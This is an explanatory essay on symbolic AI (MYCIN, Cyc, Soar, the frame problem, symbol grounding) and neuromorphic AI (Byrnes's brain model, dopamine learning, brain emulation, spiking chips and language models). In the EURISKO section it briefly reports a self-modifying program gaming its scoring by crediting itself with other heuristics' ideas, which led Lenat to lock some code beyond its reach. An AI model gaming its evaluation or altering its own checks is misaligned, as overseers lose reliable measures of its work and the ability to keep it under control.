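Whether language models refute the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* describes an argument by David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau about the loosest reading, in which every 0 and 1 in a computer is a symbol. Under that reading, the hypothesis means only that intelligence can run on a digital machine, and language models support it trivially. In the stricter reading, symbols stand for things like cats and infections, and programs reason by combining these symbols. The philosopher John Haugeland named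 this narrower tradition "good old-fashioned AI" in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*.

### Why symbols looked like a route to general intelligence

Symbols combine freely. A system that can represent "Ann trusts Ben" can also represent "Ben trusts Ann" and "Carl hopes that Ann trusts Ben", without separate training on each. Logic also separates meanings that English runs together. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but their logical forms differ:

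- There is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
- For every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother.

People can also inspect explicit knowledge. If a symbolic program gives a wrong answer, an engineer can trace the steps, find the false statement and correct it, which nobody can do reliably with the weights of a neural network.

The third attraction is exact inference. A valid rule never leads from true statements to a false one, so a chain of a thousand steps is as safe as a single step. This matters for a machine meant to reason further than people can. But outside mathematics, most useful premises have exceptions, so the risk of error grows with the length of the argument. Lenat and Marcus accept this and call the results of such reasoning strong arguments rather than proofs.

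### Inference forwards and backwards

A rule-based program has two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and rules and an inference engine that applies them. Suppose the knowledge base contains two rules:

- Rule 1: If the battery is flat, the robot stops.
- Rule 2: If the robot stops, the delivery is late.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine matches the fact "the battery is flat" with the first half of Rule 1 and adds "the robot stops". This new statement matches the first half of Rule 2, so the engine adds "the delivery is late".

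Backward chaining starts from a question. To find out whether the delivery is late, the engine searches for a rule that ends in that conclusion and finds Rule 2. Rule 2 depends on whether the robot has stopped, which leads the engine to Rule 1, and Rule 1 depends on the state of the battery. No rule can determine that, so the engine prompts the user for it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that both methods support the same conclusion but make the program behave quite differently. Forward chaining derives whatever follows from the data, however irrelevant, while backward chaining requests only facts that bear on the goal.

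### Heuristic search

Rules usually allow many next steps, and a program has to choose among them. If each position leads to B others, a search D steps deep has to consider about B^D positions. A typical turn in chess has around 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means considering 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. A program that considers only the three most promising moves at each turn examines 3^6, or 729, positions, but it will miss a winning move that looks bad at first.

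A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing promising steps. Newell and Simon thought intelligence consists largely in keeping the search small. They noted that chess programs of the time often examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred, so they thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Sutton later cited the match in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as an example of computing power beating human insight.

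Some problems need a new description more than a better search. One example is the problem of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. A program could try arrangements for a very long time, but describing the squares by colour shows that the task is impossible, because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Newell and Simon said that how a program might find such a description for itself was largely unexplored. In most symbolic programs, the designer chose the description and so did much of the thinking, but a superintelligence would have to choose its own descriptions.

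### MYCIN

MYCIN was a program for diagnosing infections, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s with help from doctors. It had about 500 rules and worked mainly by backward chaining, prompting the doctor for test results and symptoms as needed. Few of the rules were certain, so most carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true).

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as

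X + Y(1 − X)

Combining 0.6 and 0.5 gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second piece of evidence removes half the doubt the first left.

Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. MYCIN at first added up the support and the opposition separately and subtracted one from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a case in which eight or nine rules brought the support to 0.999 and a single contrary rule of 0.8 cut it to 0.199, just below the level at which MYCIN ignored a conclusion. The developers changed the formula for mixed evidence to

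(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

which gives more than 0.99 in the same case. The method still overstated weak evidence. Ten rules of 0.2 each combine to 0.89, even if all ten reflect the same underlying symptom. The factors also mixed probability with danger, since the developers gave extra weight to a bacterium that often kills burn patients so that doctors would not overlook it.

*Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors contradicted the formulas for combining them. According to Heckerman and Shortliffe in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, many of the factors' limits are overcome by belief networks, which record explicitly which facts depend on which and follow the laws of probability. The fault therefore lay in MYCIN's arithmetic rather than its use of explicit knowledge.

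MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases, one from MYCIN and nine from people. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing who wrote them or that some came from a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
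|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| The patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The patients' own doctors also covered every treatable cause, but they often did so by giving several broad-spectrum drugs where one or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective. Its lead over the best Stanford specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so the study is stronger evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it outperformed them. People had also examined the patients and written the summaries that MYCIN used. Still, MYCIN performed at an expert level in 1979 without any learning.

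*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules compress a deeper understanding of disease, which the program lacks. For example, a rule might forbid the antibiotic tetracycline for young children without recording that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can decide that saving a child's life matters more than stained teeth, but a program that has only the rule cannot.

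### From self-improving heuristics to Cyc

Symbolic AI also produced an early self-modifying program. In 1976 Douglas Lenat wrote AM, which started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. It rediscovered prime numbers and a famous conjecture about them, but then stopped producing interesting ideas. Wolfram (2023) points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that it is easy to produce true theorems mechanically but hard to know which ones mathematicians would care about.

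Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could change its own heuristics as well. In 1981 it helped him win a national tournament for designing fictional space fleets, though Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit. One heuristic it invented reached almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of other heuristics' best ideas. Lenat had to put some code where the program could not alter it. EURISKO eventually stopped producing new ideas too.

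Lenat concluded that such programs needed common sense. He told WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that around 1983 he saw nearly every branch of AI hit "the same brick wall" for lack of it. His standard illustration was a medical program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles. In 1984 he started Cyc to write down what everybody knows. Lenat (1995) gives some examples:

- You have to be awake to eat.
- You cannot remember events that have not happened yet.
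- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

The plan had three stages. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc could understand ordinary text. Cyc would then learn by reading until it caught up with human knowledge, and after that it would run its own experiments. This was effectively a route to superintelligence, though not described as one, and a clear test of whether enough hand-entered knowledge leads to general intelligence.

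### How Cyc reasons

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc would decide whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It has rules such as "people love their children", "a daughter is one of someone's children", "a first step is a significant accomplishment", "an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy" and "happy people smile". Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules with the facts until it reaches a contradiction. It can then print the chain of steps as its explanation.

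General rules greatly reduce the number of statements people have to enter by hand. Cyc would need on the order of 100 million separate statements to distinguish every pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing, such as moose and mouse. Its builders instead gave it the biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

Speed was a harder problem, because a logic expressive enough for statements like "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes…" is also extremely slow to reason in. Cyc's builders wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. A general theorem prover was the fallback for anything the others could not handle. Lenat admits in a footnote that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row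 had timed out on reaching it. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. The project was founded on general reasoning, but this result means that people had to supply methods of thinking as well as facts.

### What forty years of Cyc achieved

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 and contained tens of millions of assertions. His labour estimate was about right, but Cyc did not start learning mainly by reading when he expected. He first put the date at about 1995 and later postponed it more than once, and Cyc never learned this way on any scale that outsiders could see.

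Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a financial application that flagged possible insider dealing. Cyc had learned from an organisational chart that two people once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other. This inference is sensible but falls far short of scientific discovery.

Judgements of Cyc vary. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Liu's *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary, puts the project's cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Marcus is more sympathetic in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*. He does not expect Cyc to replace language models, but thinks the job of getting machines to reason about common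 sense "still must be done".

A budget on the scale of modern AI might not have helped Cyc much. Ineffable Intelligence raised more than five times Cyc's whole cost in its first major round, but Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got *less* done in total because their work became less coherent. Secrecy is a better explanation for Cyc's small influence, though it doesn't explain why Cyc failed to learn by itself. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that researchers outside the company may have ignored Cyc because it was a closed system.

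Language models have since weakened the original case for entering common sense by hand. Cyc's builders looked for knowledge that Lenat thought was too obvious for anyone to publish. If a horse goes into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" becomes "roof", "its" refers to the barn. By about 2020, language models scored around 90% on Winograd schemas, a test made of similar pairs of sentences. They apparently learned the necessary facts from sentences that depend on them, even though writers seldom state those facts outright.

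### Soar and ACT-R

Other symbolic researchers thought that how a mind is organised mattered more than how many facts it holds. They designed cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thinking. Newell spent his last decade on one of these, Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom from the early 1980s.

Soar keeps a description of the current situation in its working memory. All the rules that match this description fire together and suggest possible actions, and Soar picks one and carries it out. If the rules do not settle which action is best, Soar reaches an impasse and makes resolving it a new goal. It might resolve the impasse by working out where each action would lead. It then stores the answer as a new rule, a process known as chunking. For example, once a delivery robot running Soar has worked out that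 the left-hand corridor is locked at night, it will turn right the next night without repeating the reasoning.

Soar, a symbolic system, can write some of its own rules through chunking. But chunking mostly makes Soar faster at reaching conclusions that its existing knowledge already implied, and some of the learned rules take so long to match that they slow the system down. People wrote the more than 5,000 rules needed for Soar's best-known application, a set of simulated pilots for American military exercises in the 1990s. ACT-R, John Anderson's architecture at Carnegie Mellon University, is designed to reproduce human thinking, including its delays and memory lapses. Reproducing these limits makes ACT-R useful in psychology but an odd starting point for superintelligence.

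### Dreyfus and tacit skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI from 1965 onwards, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not follow rules. A beginner at driving may change gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver responds to the road. He also argued that rules cannot cover everything, because someone has to judge when each rule applies. If another rule decides that, something must decide when to apply that rule, and so on. Dreyfus thought people stop the regress with a practical sense of the situation, which comes from having a body and growing up in a culture.

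Newell and Simon answered part of this criticism. Research on chess masters suggested that they recognise about 50,000 patterns on the board, each linked to a suitable response. Recognition feels like intuition because it is quick, and a program could store the same patterns as symbols. Dreyfus also underrated what machines could do by other means, and in 1967 he lost a chess game to a program called Mac Hack.

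No chess master can list the 50,000 patterns, which makes them hard to write down as rules. Dreyfus's argument has held up very well as an objection to rules that people write down, but his larger claim, that skill cannot consist of symbols at all, remains unproved. Neural networks show that a system can have skill without explicit rules. This counts against Newell and Simon's claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, but leaves open whether they are sufficient.

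### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the frame problem in 1969, while trying to describe actions in logic. Suppose a robot paints a door red. A program can infer from an axiom about painting that the door is now red, but not that the door is still in the same place or that the lights are still on. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the designer might need close to 100,000 extra axioms to specify what does not change.

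The obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless something changes it. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this can go wrong, using an example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The natural conclusion is that the man dies, but the standard logics also allowed a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives. Each story contains one unexpected change, so the logics gave no basis for choosing the right one.

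Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution uses one axiom for each property. For example, a cup is on the table after an action if the action put it there, or if it was already there and the action did not remove it. This takes 1,000 axioms instead of 100,000, but the designer must know every action that can affect each property.

Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett saw a wider problem, which Reiter's axioms do not address. A robot with millions of stored facts has to find the few that matter now without checking all the others. This problem applies to explicit symbols in general, whether a person or a machine wrote the facts. Symbolic researchers responded with heuristics and with methods like Cyc's division of knowledge into contexts. Trained networks learn from examples what to attend to, and they often succeed, but no known theory guarantees that they will.

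### Symbol grounding

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* that the critical problem with symbolic AI is that nothing inside a program connects its symbols with the things they represent. A program that concludes "Fluffy is a mammal" from "Fluffy is a cat" would work just as well if its symbols were g2536, g0083 and g0537. Usually the program's users connect the symbols with real things when they choose what to type and interpret the answer. Brooks compares the program to someone who knows no Korean and has only a Korean-to-Korean dictionary.

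Newell and Simon's definition of designation contains a reply to the grounding objection. If a camera makes the program store "cat" when a cat walks past, and the program then opens the cat flap, its symbol does depend on cats and affect them. The difficulty was practical, since for decades no one could write rules that recognised a cat in a picture. Neural networks can now do this. The objection applies to any symbols without perception, whoever entered them, and so in some degree to a language model trained only on text. It matters much less in pure mathematics, where definitions supply most of the meaning that a proof needs.

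### Brittleness and the cost of knowledge

Symbolic programs tend to fail abruptly in situations their builders didn't foresee. Lenat blamed missing knowledge, which is part of the cause, and default rules with exceptions help with some of the rest. But exact matching is itself brittle. If a rule mentions "red spots" and the nurse types "pink rash", the rule does nothing until someone adds a link between the two. A network trained on enough text treats the phrases as similar without anyone adding that link.

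The effort of acquiring knowledge, by contrast, is an objection only to entering it by hand. Symbolic AI researchers knew this early on. In 1976 a Stanford program called Meta-DENDRAL used laboratory data to work out new rules for how certain molecules break apart, and chemists found the rules useful. But such programs searched for rules within a vocabulary that people had chosen, and none learned across many fields.

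Lenat and Marcus propose combining the two kinds of system so that each can check the other. They would doubt a language model's claim if no logical argument supports it, and a logical conclusion if people have written nothing like it. DeepMind's AlphaProof already divides mathematical work in a similar way, between a neural network and a proof checker.

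## Neuromorphic AI, in algorithms and in chips

The human brain acquires common sense without anyone entering it as rules, so it is an obvious model for AI. The word "neuromorphic" covers both AI methods inspired by the brain and chips that imitate its brief pulses, called spikes. Supporters of neuromorphic AI argue that the brain proves general intelligence is possible, and that engineers need to copy only its main principles. Neuromorphic chips already exist, but so far they have made some tasks more efficient to compute, without giving AI new abilities.

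### Byrnes's two subsystems

Bostrom thought in 2014 that perhaps only a few basic principles of the brain remained to be discovered. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has since made a detailed proposal about what they are. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts:

- **The Learning Subsystem** makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Genes provide its layout and its learning methods, but its adjustable connections start out random, as in an untrained neural network. Its outputs are useless until experience shapes them.
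- **The Steering Subsystem** consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains reactions and drives that the genes specify, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

On this view, a squirrel and a person can have similar learning methods and still learn very different things. The squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while the person's might reward social status. Similarly, an engineer can train one algorithm to play either chess or Go by changing its rewards and data.

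The division would explain why the brain processes vision twice. A mouse has to run from a bird the first time it sees one, so its genes must connect the sight of a growing dark shape overhead to the muscles for running. They cannot do this through the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns, so genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. The connection instead runs through a separate detector in the brainstem.

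An AI built on these lines would be close to a known kind of reinforcement learning, as Byrnes explains in *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*. One part would choose actions, another would estimate their value, and the system would plan with a learned model of the world. Byrnes thinks it would also need innate curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an innate interest in people and language. With curiosity alone, it might look for patterns in the shapes of clouds forever. Its builders could also give it drives that no animal has, which raises safety questions. The builders would not have to understand everything an adult brain has learned, just as a programmer can train a network to recognise images without knowing what each weight does.

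Byrnes supports the proposal by comparing species. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. The tissue that Byrnes thinks learns from scratch therefore tends to take up more of the brain in more flexible animals. But a region's size does not show how much of its wiring the genes specify.

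Changing the input to a region of cortex is a better test. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported rerouting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex but less neatly arranged. This suggests that different areas of cortex learn in similar ways and owe much of their function to their input. It does not show that they start out random. Kittens have some angle-sensitive cells before they have seen anything, although spontaneous activity in their eyes may have trained those cells.

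In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone endorses Byrnes's division but also describes his own 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific training goals, each suited to a different part of the cortex. If so, an engineer who copied the cortex's learning method and gave it a single reward might get something far less capable than a brain. There could then be many principles still to discover, even if the learning method is simple.

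### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-tested link between the brain and reinforcement learning involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release. These neurons appear to signal the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1 for simplicity. The errors should then be:

| Situation | Calculation | Error |
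|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 |
| After training, the light comes on | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 |
| After training, juice arrives as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys. Their dopamine neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the burst came at the signal and the juice had no effect. If the juice failed to arrive, the neurons fell quiet when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that these responses matched temporal-difference errors in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

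The match in recordings could be a coincidence, so later experimenters controlled the neurons directly. Animals normally learn little about a second cue if a first one already predicts the reward, because the reward then produces no error. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when such a predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about the second cue, as they should if dopamine acts as the error signal.

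An idea from AI later led to a discovery about the brain. DeepMind researchers had improved their game-playing agents by having them predict a range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) looked for the same kind of prediction in recordings from mice and found that some dopamine neurons responded as though the expected reward was large, and others as though it was small.

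The theory still has critics. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured dopamine in mice and found patterns that standard temporal-difference models did not predict. They proposed that dopamine instead helps an animal work out what caused a reward. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) ran their own experiments and replied that a temporal-difference model does fit if it properly represents the time between trials. Some dopamine neurons also respond to movement, novelty or threats, which a single reward error does not obviously explain.

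Together these experiments are strong evidence that the brain learns from something close to a temporal-difference error. But they support only part of Byrnes's picture, because they provide little evidence about how the cortex builds its model of the world or whether it starts from random connections. Engineers have also used temporal-difference learning since the 1980s, so AI already has the best-established principle.

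### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain instead of extracting its principles. As Bostrom describes it, the process has three stages:

1. **Scan.** Technicians freeze the brain or turn it into a glass-like solid, cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice through microscopes.
2. **Map.** Software traces the neurons through the images and produces a map of their connections, known as a connectome.
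3. **Simulate.** Programmers combine the map with a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very powerful computer.

Whole brain emulation requires very advanced technology but no deep new theory of intelligence. Bostrom expected a crude emulation, with a distorted human-like mind, to come before a faithful one. Neuromorphic AI could come even earlier, because an emulation works only if nearly everything in it is right, while an engineer can use a single discovery about how a neural circuit learns before the rest of the brain is understood.

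A 2024 study of the fruit fly's visual system shows how this could happen. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model that is partly an emulation and partly an ordinary trained network. They copied its wiring from a map of the fly's motion-detecting circuits. The map did not include the neurons' electrical properties, so they found values for these by using gradient descent to train the network to detect motion in videos. The activity of the simulated neurons then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

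Connectomes have grown quickly since then, though they still cover only small brains or small pieces of large ones.

| Map | Year | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Brain of a female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 neurons, about 50 million connections |
| A cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | About 57,000 cells, 150 million connections |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 200,000 cells, 523 million connections |
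| Central nervous system of a male fruit fly | 2026 | About 166,700 neurons |

The images of the human fragment alone took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain is about a million times larger, so the same method would produce more than a million petabytes.

The fly maps have already led to working simulations. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the female fly's brain in which every neuron had the same electrical properties and only the wiring differed. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). These results suggest that wiring alone determines a surprising amount of behaviour. But the circuits that move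 a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, which the female brain map does not include, so a separate controller had to turn the brain's output into steps. The male map also covers the nerve cord.

Eon's fly cannot form memories, because the strengths of its connections never change. This is the most important gap for anyone hoping to build a superintelligence. A connectome records the results of learning but not the rules by which the connections changed. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* argues more generally that understanding how a brain works takes much more than a map. The roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but no one seems to have simulated the worm's full range of behaviour.

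Other researchers plan to model the human brain from data, without a complete wiring map. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train such a model on data collected over five years, and reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Even a model that predicted brain activity well might not reveal how the brain learns.

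### Spiking neurons

Most neuromorphic chips use much simpler neurons than the ones in a brain. The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Eon's fly also uses. The neuron's voltage V rises with its input and leaks away over time:

τ · dV/dt = −V + D

The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks. D is the drive, the voltage that the present input would eventually produce if the neuron never fired. When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends out a spike and V returns to zero. Starting from zero, a constant drive above the threshold produces a spike after

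T = τ · ln(D / (D − θ))

With a time constant of 20 ms, a drive of 20 mV and a threshold of 15 mV, the interval between spikes is 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 ms, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. Raising the drive to 30 mV makes it fire more often, cutting the interval to 14 ms. A drive of 14 mV never produces a spike because it is below the threshold.

A digital chip calculates this in small time steps. In the version in *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), each step adds the new input to the stored voltage, checks the total against the threshold, and then either resets the voltage or multiplies it by a decay factor. For steps of 1 ms and a time constant of 20 ms, this factor is about 0.95.

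Neuromorphic chips save energy mainly by skipping inputs that don't spike. If only 50 of a neuron's 1,000 inputs spike in a given step, the chip adds up 50 weights, while an ordinary network would usually perform 1,000 multiplications. The chips also save energy by storing each weight next to the circuit that uses it, whereas ordinary processors spend much of their energy moving weights to and from separate memory.

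### Two ways to train spiking networks

Biological neurons seem to learn partly from the timing of their spikes. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that a connection between rat neurons in a dish grew stronger if the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fired just after. A simple version of the rule changes the connection by

±A · e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the time between the two spikes, and the sign is positive if the sender fired first. With A = 1% and τ = 20 ms, a gap of 10 ms changes the connection by about 0.6%.

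This rule suits a chip, because updating a connection requires information only from the two neurons it joins. But the rule strengthens connections that predict a spike whether or not the spike led to anything useful. In the brain, dopamine may provide information about usefulness. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that connections in slices of mouse striatum grew if dopamine arrived within about two seconds of their activity. But one burst of dopamine reaches many connections at once, while gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each weight.

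Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook (2015) used spike timing to train a network to recognise handwritten digits from unlabelled images, and it reached 95% accuracy. Spiking networks trained by gradient descent exceed 99% on the same easy test, though the comparison is not quite fair because they learn from labelled examples. Still, no one has used spike timing alone to train anything like a modern language model.

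Gradient descent has difficulty with spikes because a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to whether a neuron fires, so the slope of the error is zero and gives no direction for improvement. One remedy is to keep real spikes when the network runs but use a smooth curve when calculating the corrections. Another is to train an ordinary network first and convert its numbers into spike counts. Xu and colleagues note that training with the smooth-curve method usually takes a lot of computing resources, and that conversion tends to need many time steps, which use more energy.

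Brain-like detail also makes models harder to scale, so the most capable spiking models are among the least faithful to biology. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs work best on many calculations at once, but a realistic neuron's voltage depends on what it did in the previous step. All-or-nothing spikes also carry too little information for stable training of large models. Pan and colleagues therefore remove resets and other dynamics during training and expand the numbers into spikes only when the model runs.

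### The largest neuromorphic machines

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 holds up to a million neurons and 120 million connections, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Intel (2024) combined 1,152 of these chips in Hala Point, then the largest neuromorphic machine. Two newer machines support more neurons. One is Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, which has 2 billion (*World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU*, 2025). insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) gives the technical details. The other, SpiNNcloud at TU Dresden, uses SpiNNaker2 chips, each with 152 small conventional processors that simulate neurons in software. NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025) gives its capacity.

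| Machine | Neurons | Connections | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts |
| SpiNNcloud | Up to 5 billion in real time | – | – |

These machines are less like animal brains than their neuron counts suggest. Intel compares Hala Point to an owl's brain, and Darwin Monkey's name implies a similar comparison. But Hala Point has about 110 connections per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, while a neuron in the cortex typically has thousands.

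Intel's main efficiency figure for Hala Point, 15 trillion operations a second per watt, would rival good GPUs, but it also needs careful interpretation. The test network had 14,784 layers and processed random noise, so it performed no task and had no accuracy to measure. Intel had also removed nine-tenths of the network's connections and kept only a tenth of its neurons active. The reported total of 20 quadrillion operations a second is about 50 times the number of connections the machine can process per second, so it apparently counts operations that the chips skipped.

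Results on real tasks are more useful. IBM's NorthPole chip, which places memory beside computation but does not strictly use spikes, is up to five times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 GPU at recognising images. Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* reports that SpiNNaker2 chips are 18 times as efficient as GPUs. These ratios vary greatly with the task and the number of inputs the GPU processes at once.

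### Language models on neuromorphic chips

The most informative comparison for general AI comes from Abreu, Zhu and colleagues' *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). They adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on the Loihi 2 chip. Each weight is either zero or a single fixed value with a plus or minus sign, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. The table shows their results for texts of 8,000 tokens. The Jetson is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, and the Loihi 2 figures are preliminary estimates.

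| Hardware and model | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Energy per token read | Average accuracy on six language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model | 41.5 | 405 mJ | 3.7 mJ | About 40% |
| Jetson, Qwen2 (500 million weights) | 15.4 | 839 mJ | 4.4 mJ | 51% |
| H100, adapted model | 13.2 | 9,900 mJ | 1.4 mJ | About 40% |

Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as the Jetson while using half the energy, but it ran a weaker model. That adapted model scored close to the 33% or so expected from random guessing on these multiple-choice tests.

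The H100's poor result for writing is misleading. The chip can read all the weights of a model this small from memory in under half a millisecond, yet it took 76 milliseconds per token, which suggests that it spent most of the time waiting for software. The test also served only one user, whereas data centres normally serve many at once and use each read of the weights for all of them. When the H100 read a long text and could process many tokens together, it used less than half as much energy as Loihi 2.

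Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the same model to set small signals to zero, so that the chip could skip about 80% of its arithmetic. Average accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. Nobody has yet run the new model on the chip, but the team projects from earlier measurements that Loihi 2 would write 224 tokens a second for 75 mJ each, and read a 500-token text 37 times as fast as a transformer on the Jetson. For an 8,000-token text, the projected speedup falls to six times, because the Jetson works more efficiently on longer texts.

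Much larger spiking language models exist, but they run mainly on GPUs. *SpikingBrain* (2025) introduced models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights and reported that they matched many open models with less than 2% of the usual training data. They needed so little because they started from models that were already trained. For the 2026 version, Pan and colleagues converted the transformer Qwen3-4B and kept over 95% of its average performance. Expanding the numbers into spikes lowered performance by another 0.7%, and in a simulated chip it cut power use by almost half compared with ordinary arithmetic of the same precision.

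Other studies report larger savings. Xu and colleagues report up to 13 times less energy than a compressed conventional model, and *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a spiking model of about 1.5 billion weights that was 19.8 times as energy-efficient on a custom-configured chip as on a GPU. Such estimates can rest on uncertain inputs. *SpikeBill* (2026), a simulator for predicting energy use, takes its energy values for Loihi 2 from the previous chip and multiplies them by 0.65, with a plausible range from 0.33 to 1. The energy needed to send a message between chips is not public, and *SpikeBill* assumes a range that spans a factor of 100.

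### New abilities or cheaper computation

A digital neuromorphic chip cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer cannot. A laptop can apply the same update rule to every neuron, only more slowly or with more energy. Nexithon Technologies says people can now simulate the male fly's nervous system at home. If someone discovered how the cortex learns, they could test the method on GPUs first.

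Lower energy use can still make new applications practical. Xu and colleagues mention the Speck chip, which handles simple vision tasks on 0.7 to 15 milliwatts, so a small battery can power it for a long time. TU Dresden (2025) gives SpiNNaker2's response time as under a millisecond, which suits driving and robotics. These advantages matter for machines that must react quickly on little power, but a superintelligence could run in a data centre.

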